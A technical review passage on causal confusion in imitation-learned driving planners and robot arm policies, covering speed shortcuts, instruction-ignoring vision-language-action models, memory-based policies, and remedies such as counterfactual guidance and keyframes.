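Replacing the cameras with memories lowered the score by 2.6 points on the first version of NAVSIM and by 26.3 on Bench2Drive. With only a single memory, the planner still scored 89.8 on NAVSIM. The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8, so responding better to traffic could raise a planner's score there only a little.

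The memory planner did well partly because it drove cautiously where its memories suggested heavy traffic. Its progress score was 86.0, compared with 90.0 for the camera-based planner. This difference accounts for roughly 1.7 of the 2.6 points separating their overall scores under NAVSIM's formula. Its collision score was almost as good as the camera-based planner's, since a slower car has fewer encounters in four seconds.

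The ego state also contained hints about the current traffic. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the memory planner stopped for a red light or at a crosswalk. In most of them, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, and the memory of a crosswalk ahead was enough for the planner to keep braking.

On Bench2Drive, the planner had no such hint, and its earlier decisions affected the situations it faced later. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, it completed 3.3% without infractions, compared with 36.7% for the camera-based planner. But it completed all five routes in which a car merges from a motorway ramp, because it had learned to slow down before every merge.

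Bench2Drive differs from NAVSIM in many ways, including its artificial images and longer routes, so Löwens and colleagues also used RealEngine, a simulator that runs 14 NAVSIM scenes in both open and closed loop. In open loop, the memory planner scored 87.1 and the camera-based planner scored 86.6. In closed loop, the memory planner scored 72.3 and the camera-based planner scored 88.2. Both tests used the same short scenes, so the memory planner's drop is good evidence that closing the loop itself lowers its score. When the researchers added vehicles that had not been in the recordings, the memory planner scored 28.1 and the camera-based planner scored 53.8.

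However, a long closed-loop test is not always more demanding. On another simulator, HUGSIM, the memory planner scored 32.2 and the camera-based one 36.4, even though some runs lasted nearly a minute. The 87 test scenarios came from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

Memorized test locations are an unlikely explanation for the camera-based planner's good results, even though NAVSIM's training and test drives cover many of the same streets. When Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner without any recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it there, its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

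### What the test rewards and what a planner uses

The memory experiment shows which information is enough for a high NAVSIM score, but it doesn't show that ordinary DrivoR ignores traffic. The researchers retrained the memory planner to drive without current images. DrivoR, which was trained with cameras, might respond to every pedestrian and still score only slightly higher on NAVSIM. To learn what a planner uses, researchers have to change its inputs without retraining it, as Li and colleagues did with VAD.

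*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a finer test of this kind on SparseDrive, another camera-based planner. The researchers deleted one detected road user or object at a time from the planner's internal representation and measured how much the planned path changed. They counted an object as relevant if a separate rule, based on its position, speed and type, determined that it could physically affect the car. Across 81 moments from nuScenes, deleting a relevant object changed the path on average 9.5 times as much as deleting an irrelevant one.

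SparseDrive therefore responds to the road. In some scenes, though, an irrelevant object shifted the path as much as a relevant one. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects that had influenced the plan, the standard nuScenes scores changed by less than 0.1 m, so L2 error would not have revealed the problem. Their test compares objects only with one another, so it does not measure how much the planner relied on objects relative to the car's speed.

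Look's experiments suggest that a learned planner can also fail to use what it detects well. Look kept UniAD's detection of cars and roads unchanged and replaced its learned planner with hand-written ones. In HUGSIM scenarios with a car standing in the way, UniAD's own planner hit the car in 31 of 80 cases, and the best hand-written planner hit it in 13. Across all scenarios, the hand-written planner used the same detections to avoid 31 of the learned planner's crashes into cars and finish the route. The learned planner's decisions caused these crashes, though the experiment does not show that it relied too heavily on its own speed.

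### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Closed-loop tests are slow and their results vary between runs, so engineers would like a quick open-loop score that predicts closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. For the eight planners with complete results on the first version of NAVSIM, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90, where 1 means that both tests put the planners in the same order.

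For L2 error, the paper used a separate set of seven planners and reported a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. The seven pairs it lists give −0.14. If L2 error ranked the planners perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because a lower error should go with a higher driving score. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from no relation.

The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging for NAVSIM but depends heavily on which planners are in the sample. The three weakest planners were the same on both tests, in the same order. Among the other five, the correlation falls to 0.60. Adding the camera-based DrivoR from *Driving on Memory*, which scored 93.7 on NAVSIM and 61.0 on Bench2Drive, would lower the overall correlation from 0.90 to 0.58. Löwens and colleagues had to build their own version of DrivoR for Bench2Drive, which may have lowered its score there. Still,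 a correlation that one extra planner can change this much is a weak basis for choosing between good planners.

The memory planner would fit the pattern even less well. It scores higher than five of the eight planners on NAVSIM but lower than all eight on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM may rank planners reasonably well as long as nobody designs a planner to exploit the benchmark's weaknesses.

The individual parts of the NAVSIM score help explain the disagreements. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, while collision avoidance had only 0.45. One reason for the weaker correlation is that nearly all the planners avoided collisions on NAVSIM, with scores between 97.8 and 99.5. SafeDrive had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which has little effect over four seconds but can cause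 delays on a longer route. Published Bench2Drive scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, so some differences in rank may be due to chance.

Look found a similar disagreement between nuScenes error and HUGSIM score among planners that all used the same detections. The hand-written planner with the lowest nuScenes error, 0.735 m, scored 34.9 on HUGSIM, while the one with the highest HUGSIM score, 41.8, had a nuScenes error of 0.871 m. UniAD's planner was worse than both on both measures, with an error of 0.947 m and a HUGSIM score of 32.0. These errors use the first version of the nuScenes metric.

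Engineers face a more practical version of the question when they decide whether to release an update. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained PlanTF, a planner that receives the positions and movements of nearby objects instead of camera images. They treated it as the version in service, updated it on more recordings of human driving in 12 different runs, and compared each update with the original in both open and closed loop.

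Six of the 12 updates passed each of two open-loop checks based on distance from the human path, and seven passed at least one. All seven had lower closed-loop scores than the original planner, and for three of them the drop was larger than the uncertainty of the test. One of the seven reduced the path error by about 1.5 m while its closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454, though that drop could be due to the choice of test scenes.

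Most of these closed-loop comparisons used 64 scenarios of 20 seconds each, too few to detect small changes. For one series of updates, the researchers repeated the comparison on 720 scenarios, and every final version again scored below the original.

The open-loop checks were still useful for comparing updates. For PlanTF, changes in open-loop and closed-loop scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. Open-loop error also identified the runs in which a second planner broke down completely. Li, Mao and colleagues recommend using it to catch such breakdowns and basing the release decision on closed-loop tests. PlanTF has no cameras, so their results show a weakness in the scoring that exists even when a planner has no images to use instead of its speed.

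### Giving the scene and the speed separate branches

A planner could rely less on speed if its designers controlled where speed enters the network. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, argue that planners such as VAD mix scene perception with the ego state too early, which makes speed an easy shortcut. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds an overhead view of the scene from camera images, without the ego state, and proposes a plan from it. The other proposes a plan from the ego state and a simpler visual analysis. A final module combines the two proposals according to the scene. Other methods keep the network's structure and randomly hide the ego state during training.

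On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an L2 error of 0.47 m and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 m and 0.28% for the researchers' own run of VAD. They also added its components one by one:

| Version | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single branch with ego state | 0.57 m | 0.22% |
| Two branches, combined at the end | 0.62 m | 0.15% |
| Plus training the scene branch to match the other's visual features | 0.58 m | 0.08% |
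| Plus basing the final combination on the scene | 0.52 m | 0.12% |
| Plus a task that keeps the predicted map consistent with the plan | 0.47 m | 0.12% |

Separating the branches reduced collisions but made the paths less accurate. Tang and colleagues explain that the scene branch needs the car's motion to align successive images, and that moving objects blur without it. The other components more than made up for the lost accuracy.

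To measure reliance on speed, the researchers repeated Li and colleagues' altered-speed test on three benchmarks. In each cell, VAD's result comes first and AdaptiveAD's second:

| Speed reading | nuScenes L2 error | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 / 0.47 m | 81.2 / 86.4 | 44.4 / 49.5 |
| Halved | 3.05 / 2.41 m | 78.5 / 84.6 | 41.2 / 45.8 |
| Increased by half | 3.22 / 2.74 m | 67.9 / 76.6 | 22.8 / 29.9 |
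| Zero | 5.54 / 4.08 m | 51.5 / 61.4 | 14.6 / 19.9 |

AdaptiveAD does better than VAD in every row, but it also starts from a better score. When the speed reading is zero, both planners' nuScenes errors increase about ninefold, and both lose about 30 points on Bench2Drive. On NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD loses 25 points and VAD almost 30. AdaptiveAD relies modestly less on speed than VAD, a smaller difference than the paper's "markedly greater resilience" suggests.

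Halving the speed multiplied VAD's nuScenes error by five but lowered its score on each of the other benchmarks by only about three points. Increasing the speed by half produced a similar nuScenes error but much larger drops on the other benchmarks. L2 error penalizes a path that is too short as much as one that is too long, whereas the other benchmarks' newer scores penalize driving too fast much more than driving too slowly.

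The component tests measure only accuracy and collisions under normal conditions, so they do not show which change reduced the reliance on speed. The scene branch learns to match visual features from the branch that has the ego state, and could pick up information about speed in the process, which would weaken the separation. Tang and colleagues argue from the network's structure that this effect is negligible. This could be checked directly by testing whether the car's speed can be recovered from the scene branch's features, and whether that becomes easier after the matching step.

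## Which visual cues mislead robot arms, and when do they ignore instructions?

A robot arm can learn the wrong cue even when its policy sees only the current camera images, with no speed reading or past frames to copy from. In many training sets, the layout of the scene is enough to predict which task the demonstrator performed and where the object stood. Policies trained on such recordings often fail when the camera or the object changes position. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, some perform the scene's usual task, while others reach for where the requested object stood during training.

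### How a vision-language-action model learns

Most of the policies in this section are vision-language-action models. Engineers build them by taking a pretrained vision-language model and adding a part that outputs arm movements. They usually train the result on recordings from many robots, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks they care about. Each demonstration comes with a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The method is still behavioral cloning, with the instruction as one more input.

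Many recent models, including π0 and π0.5, generate their movements by flow matching. During training, the network receives a blend of random noise $x_0$ and a demonstrated action chunk $x_1$:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

The policy takes this blend, along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the "velocity" $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated actions. When deployed, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps along the predicted velocity until it has a chunk of actions to carry out.

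The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a simulated tabletop with four ten-task suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score above 90% by memorizing where the objects are.

### Cameras, backgrounds and irrelevant objects

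Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and variants trained on LIBERO and changed one aspect of the test scenes at a time. The first three columns of figures are success rates in percent, and the last is the average loss across all ten:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | |
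| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 23 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 30 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 62 |

Ordinary covariate shift could explain the large drop after a camera change, because a policy has to convert image positions into arm movements and a new viewpoint changes that conversion. The drop is therefore not good evidence of causal confusion. Background textures are a better test, because the pattern on a table should not affect how the arm moves. When the textures changed, OpenVLA-OFT lost 5 points, the original OpenVLA lost 51, and WorldVLA lost 65.

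A camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal, partly because Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera in their test and left the wrist view unchanged. But the wrist view is also informative on its own, since three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials when they replaced the external image with a black frame.

They also measured the effect of adding irrelevant objects separately from the effect of moving the target. Five of the models lost little performance when extra objects appeared, but performance dropped sharply when the target was moved.

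Recent models do better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the changes, though new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered scenes, without extra training.

### Learning which image features matter

Irrelevant objects can do more harm if they were present in every demonstration and are then removed. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two simulated arms to pass a red cube from one to the other while six other cubes stood in fixed places. Their baseline was ACT, a widely used policy that predicts action chunks. It completed the transfer in 89% of trials with the extra cubes present and 23% without them. When they were missing, it still touched the red cube in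 87% of trials but lifted it in only 54%, so their absence mostly disrupted the steps after first contact.

Their remedy, Causal-ACT, adapts an intervention method from de Haan and colleagues. An image network turns each camera picture into 153,600 numbers, and at every training step a random mask sets about half of them to zero. The policy also receives the mask, so one network learns to act on many subsets of the image features. After training, the researchers run the policy with various masks and record a reward for how far it gets with the task. A linear regression estimates how much each feature contributes to that reward, and the search increasingly selects masks that keep the useful features. The final policy uses the best mask.

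Causal-ACT completed 82% of transfers without the extra cubes according to the paper's results table, or 88% according to its text. With a random mask instead of the chosen one, it completed 48%. So training with masks accounts for part of the improvement, and searching for a mask accounts for the rest.

Varying the extra cubes in the demonstrations was a simpler remedy and, in the best case, worked even better. Ordinary ACT completed 91% of transfers when the demonstrations contained anywhere from one to six extra cubes, in varying colours and positions, but only 34% to 61% when most demonstrations contained many cubes. This approach needs new demonstrations, whereas Causal-ACT needs trial runs with a reward.

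There are $2^{153600}$ possible masks, so the search can try only a tiny share of them. Chen and colleagues also argue that the method works even if the image features depend on one another. Their proof shows that the expert's rule is still well defined in that case, but not that a mask can isolate the relevant information. If one feature mixes the red cube with its neighbour, no mask can keep one and drop the other. The experiments cover a single simulated task.

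### When the instruction adds nothing

Rewording the instruction had one of the smallest effects in the LIBERO-Plus tests. The models might understand paraphrases well, or they might make little use of the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain why training may not discourage the second possibility. Let $o$ be the camera images, $c$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the policy has seen the images, is

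$$I(c;\,a \mid o) \;=\; H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid o,a) \;\le\; H(c \mid o)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If every scene in the training data comes with one task, the images already identify the instruction. Then $H(c \mid o)$ is zero, and reading the instruction cannot improve prediction. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, the instruction can add up to 3.3 bits. If one task accounts for 99% of a scene's demonstrations and a second task for the rest, it can add at most 0.08 bits.

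The scene is then a nuisance correlate of the demonstrator's actions, because whoever planned the recordings chose a task that determined both. A policy can ignore the instruction and predict the actions from the scene, but a policy that follows the instruction predicts the recordings equally well, so training gives no reason to prefer either.

### Removing the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another without. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the policy with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the one without succeeded in 44.6%. This comparison doesn't show whether policies that receive instructions ignore them.

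Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, therefore tested policies that had trained with instructions and removed the instruction only at test time. The table gives success rates on LIBERO from both papers, in percent:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' baseline | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
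| Lian and colleagues' baseline | Absent in training and testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed for testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Removed for testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | Present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Removed for testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

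The Goal suite is the exception, as the inequality predicts. All ten of its tasks share one scene, so the images don't show which task to do, and a success rate near 10% is what guessing would give. Fei and colleagues also blanked OpenVLA-OFT's instructions but report a significant drop only in the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

π0 depended on the instruction much more than the other policies. That does not prove that it understood the instruction, since an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input and a policy can use words without connecting them to what it sees.

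Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that, given the instruction "xxx", still picked up the salad dressing with almost the same movement as before. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

### Asking for a different object

A blank instruction leaves the robot without a correct task. A stricter test asks for something different that is also possible in the same scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks and 50 trials of each. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the task, and took the same two measurements for the scene's original training task. The figures are percentages:

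| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed request | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The usual-task column is more informative than the completion rate because it shows the robot completing a task that nobody had asked for. A low completion rate alone could mean that the robot lacks the skill to handle a new object. In a follow-up on the Spatial suite, the researchers removed the usual object and kept the new instruction. Average success for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20% to 40%, so the usual object had been drawing the arm away from the requested one.

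The same failures occurred on a real arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical white cups, all 20 demonstrations used the middle one. When asked for the left cup, the robot took the middle one in 8 of 10 trials. But with soft drink cans of different brands, it went for the requested can in 19 of 20 trials on the two rarer requests. In a longer task, the robot was trained on demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, it often moved the banana too.

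### Going to where the object used to stand

A policy can also respond to the instruction and still go to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on LIBERO scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In a second test, they left the scene alone and requested a different object, which had stood somewhere else in its own training demonstrations. The arm could then go to the location for the scene's usual task, the requested object's old location, or the requested object itself.

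| Model | Object moved: went to its old place | New request: went to place of scene's usual task | New request: went to requested object's old place | New request: went to requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 of 200 | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 199 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
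| π0 | 197 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 121 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene rather than the instruction. In the three π models, the instruction changed where the arm went, but mainly by triggering a familiar movement. Zhang, Li and colleagues call these the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut.

Some of the π models' errors on LIBERO-CF may also be instruction shortcuts. In the Object suite's demonstrations, every requested object stood at one of two fixed positions. If the scene's usual object now stands where the requested object used to, an arm that goes to that position touches the usual object, and the benchmark counts this as following the scene.

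The researchers next examined whether the models could find the moved object. They measured attention, which here means the weight a model gives to each part of the image when processing the object's name. In π0.5, attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average. In the four other models they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. π0.5 had apparently located the object, but its arm usually went elsewhere.

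High attention does not prove that a network uses the information, so the researchers also blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can affect the action indirectly, by changing how the network processes the image that guides the arm, or directly, by reaching the part that generates actions. This test used a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, and the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

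The two routes therefore send the arm in different directions once the object moves. They are not fully separate, because image features can also encode memorized positions, and the image influences the internal representation of the instruction.

### Why the same training produces both failures

In a typical set of demonstrations, at least three rules predict the same movement:

| Rule | Familiar scene | Requested object moved | Different object requested |
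|---|---|---|---|
| Find the requested object in the image | Right | Right | Right |
| Go where the requested object stood in training | Right | Wrong | Right only if it still stands there |
| Repeat the scene's usual movement | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

All three have the same training loss, so the demonstrations cannot determine which one a policy learns. Earlier training seems to affect which one it learns. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 already differed from π0 and π0-FAST in its attention to moved objects before the three models were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations.

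Lian and colleagues recommend collecting data in scenes where several tasks are possible, which makes the third rule fail during training. The second rule can still work, however. LIBERO's Goal suite already has ten tasks in one scene, and its policies do need their instructions. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues moved the objects in that suite, π0.5 succeeded in only 33.2% of trials and π0 in 14.0%, compared with more than 95% in the original scenes. The objects' positions also have to vary across the demonstrations, because otherwise a policy gains nothing by locating them.

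### Amplifying the instruction's effect

Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance, which changes how a trained policy chooses its actions. At each decision, the robot computes one action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{with}}$, and another without it, $a_{\text{without}}$. The difference between them estimates what the instruction contributes, and the method enlarges it:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

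Suppose the robot would move 10 cm left without an instruction, towards the usual cup, and 6 cm left when asked for the cup on the right. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. With $\omega = 1$ the policy is unchanged. With $\omega = 1.5$ the arm moves 4 cm left, and with $\omega = 3$ it moves 2 cm right. Higher values strengthen the instruction's effect but eventually make the movements inaccurate. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

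The simplest version uses the same policy for both predictions and blanks the instruction for one of them. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. A second version, which uses a separate policy trained only on images, raised it to 21.7% and reduced how often the robot completed the usual task instead of the requested one from 60.9% to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. On the real arm, the second version raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points, but when asked for the left cup, the robot still took the middle one in 7 of 10 trials.

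Image generators often use a similar technique with a single network, randomly dropping the text during training so that the network learns to work with and without it. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, the problem got much worse. In the Spatial suite, the robot touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials, down from 39.3%. Dropping the instruction gives the network more practice at acting from the scene alone.

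Guidance increases computing time from about 80 to 130 milliseconds per action chunk, and the second version also uses twice as much memory. Guidance cannot give the policy a skill it lacks. When the policy was trained on no demonstrations of taking the left cup, the robot failed all 10 trials with or without guidance. With two demonstrations, it succeeded in 4 trials without guidance and 8 with it.

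### Training the policy to use the instruction

LangForce changes training instead. Lian and colleagues start from Bayes' rule:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o,c)}{p(a \mid o)} \;=\; \log p(c \mid o,a) - \log p(c \mid o)$$

The left side compares how likely an action is with and without the instruction. The right side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the images reveal. A policy that ignores its instruction scores zero, so the researchers want training to increase this quantity.

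The method adds 64 learned placeholders, called latent action queries, to the model's input, and passes only the information gathered in these queries to the part that generates actions. Each input in this kind of model can draw only on the inputs before it, so queries placed between the images and the instruction have access only to the images, while queries placed last have access to both.

Training teaches both arrangements to predict the demonstrated action, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A further term, with weight 0.1, rewards the image-only queries if they make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the images alone. Training prevents the model from increasing this reward by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the images. After training, the robot uses only the arrangement with the instruction, so the method does not slow it down.

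LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks whose scenes look different from the training recordings. With the queries but without the extra training branch, success there was 57.5%. On RoboCasa, LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. In real trials with four kinds of vegetable, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. With a block of a colour absent from training, they rose from 2 to 9 out of 30.

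The derivation explains these gains less well than it appears to. The image-only queries receive neither the instruction nor the demonstrated action, so they can make the instruction easier to predict only by summarizing the images better, and the equation contains a different quantity. Most of the tests also measure overall success without requesting a different task in a familiar scene. Lian and colleagues themselves regard more ambiguous training scenes as the long-term solution.

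### Separating the instruction's two effects

Counterfactual action guidance amplifies the instruction's whole effect on the arm's actions, including any tendency to move towards an object's old location. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved a can of soup, π0.5 reached the can in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but only 5 with guidance. The arm usually went to the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

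Their own method, pathway-separated guidance, treats the two routes differently. At each step of flow matching, the network predicts the velocity three times: normally ($v$), with the main camera's image features unable to use the object names ($v_{\text{no names}}$), and with the action generator unable to read the instruction directly ($v_{\text{no direct}}$). The method then combines them:

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,(v - v_{\text{no names}}) - (v - v_{\text{no direct}})$$

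The method amplifies the first bracket, which estimates how finding the named object affects the movement, and subtracts the second, which estimates the effect of the direct route. The policy needs no further training and receives no information about where the object is.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared both forms of guidance on π0.5, using the version of counterfactual guidance that needs no extra training. All figures are percentages:

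| Method | Success in original scenes | Success with objects moved | Success with new requests | Reached requested object on LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 17.7 |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 87.7 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 24.7 |
| Pathway-separated guidance | 95.2 | 44.7 | 34.3 | 30.9 |

The largest gain was in the Object suite with moved objects, where success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. This figure includes some of the tasks and starting positions that the researchers used to choose the weights in the formula. On trials with none of those tasks or starting positions, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. All the tests were in simulation. Each decision took about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

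The method can only amplify an ability that the policy already has. π0.5's attention did not pick out the barbecue sauce from its name, and guidance did not help it reach for the moved bottle. With the same method, π0, whose attention did not follow moved objects, reached the target in 6 of 500 trials.

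## Why does a longer memory mislead robots?

Some tasks are impossible without memory. Suppose a robot has to drop exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. If the bowl already held a few marshmallows, the current camera image doesn't show whether the robot has dropped one handful or two. A robot searching closed drawers for keys has the same problem, because a drawer it has checked looks just like one it hasn't.

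The obvious solution, giving the policy its past observations too, also lets it copy its last action. A longer memory adds two more problems. First, the robot's own mistakes create histories unlike any in the demonstrations. Second, some features of a history, such as elapsed time, reliably indicate progress when a demonstrator is in control but not when the policy is.

### Four tasks that need memory

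*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), named after the method it proposes, Big Picture Policies, compares four kinds of policy on a real two-armed robot. The tasks included the marshmallow task, searching six drawers, swapping the mug in a coffee machine for another one, and taking apart a stack of three coloured pieces and rebuilding it in the original order. Each policy learned a task from 200 or 250 demonstrations.

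One policy received only the current observation. Another, with "plain history", also received four or five past observations, spaced three to eight seconds apart. The other two used past-token prediction and keyframes, two remedies described below. The figures are percentages:

| Policy | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle (share completed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
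| Current observation only | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Plain history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Keyframes (BPP) | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The puzzle column gives the average share of the task completed because full successes were rare. The keyframe policy and the past-token prediction policy each succeeded in 2 of 18 trials, and the other two policies never did. Excluding the puzzle, the averages are 17%, 10%, 25% and 53%. The small gap between no history and plain history could easily be chance. But plain history brought no overall benefit on tasks chosen because they require memory, and that needs explaining.

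Without history, the robot failed by opening and closing the same drawer repeatedly or by pressing the button after a single handful. With plain history, it often missed its grasp or stalled after opening a drawer. On the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper or went back for more when it was already holding some, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

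### More histories than demonstrations can cover

Mark and colleagues attribute these failures to poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but a set of demonstrations contains only a few hundred of them. If each grasp attempt can succeed or fail, ten attempts can produce 1,024 sequences and twenty more than a million, even before counting differences in how the arm moved.

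Demonstrations also come from a narrow part of this range, because demonstrators are good at the task. Suppose a demonstrator succeeds on 95% of attempts to scoop up marshmallows and the robot on 50%. In half of its rollouts, the robot will need four or more attempts to collect two handfuls. The demonstrator will need that many about once in 140 demonstrations, so a set of 200 would contain only one or two examples. The robot therefore has almost no relevant training data for half of its rollouts.

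Memory also prolongs the effects of a mistake. Once the arm returns to the marshmallows after a failed attempt, a policy that sees only the current image is back in a familiar situation, but a policy with 12 seconds of history keeps receiving the failed attempt as an input until 12 seconds have passed. If it fails again in the meantime, its inputs become even less familiar.

A small experiment in *Workspace Models* isolates the effect of history length. A simulated agent sees once, at a random moment, whether its goal is on the left or the right, and must be at the goal when the episode ends. It only needs to remember that one fact. Yet policies that received the full history succeeded less often as episodes grew longer, and extra demonstrations seemed to stop helping after a point.

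### Teaching the policy to keep count

Mark and colleagues tried training a policy to keep track of its progress in a simulated task where a robot enters the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change in every episode. The repeated 1s make memory necessary, because after pressing 1 the robot might need to press 1, 2 or 3 next. With plain history, the robot got 55.5% of the digits right.

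The researchers then added a second training objective, in which the part of the network that processes images had to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed so far, exactly the information the task requires. Predictions of the count improved on held-out demonstrations, but in the policy's own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The share of correct digits fell to 19.0%.

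The network had evidently learned to infer the count from features that correlate with it in demonstrations but not in rollouts. Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, and that no better training objective can make up for missing histories. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that even the ideal extra objective can backfire when it is trained on demonstrations alone, and another objective might do better. More direct evidence for their conclusion is that plain history matched keyframes on the mug task once they had collected enough demonstrations.

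### Keeping only the important moments

BPP increases coverage by shrinking the history. The policy receives the current observation and a few keyframes, which are past images from moments when something important happened. In the marshmallow task, these are the moments when marshmallows drop into the bowl. A robot that needed seven attempts then has the same kind of memory as one that needed two, with two keyframes in each.

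A vision-language model picks the keyframes. Once a second, the system shows it the latest wrist-camera image and the one before, with a yes-or-no question such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug. If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 when the answer at time $t$ is yes and 0 when it is no, the times of the keyframes are

$$\mathcal{K} = \{\,t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\,\}$$

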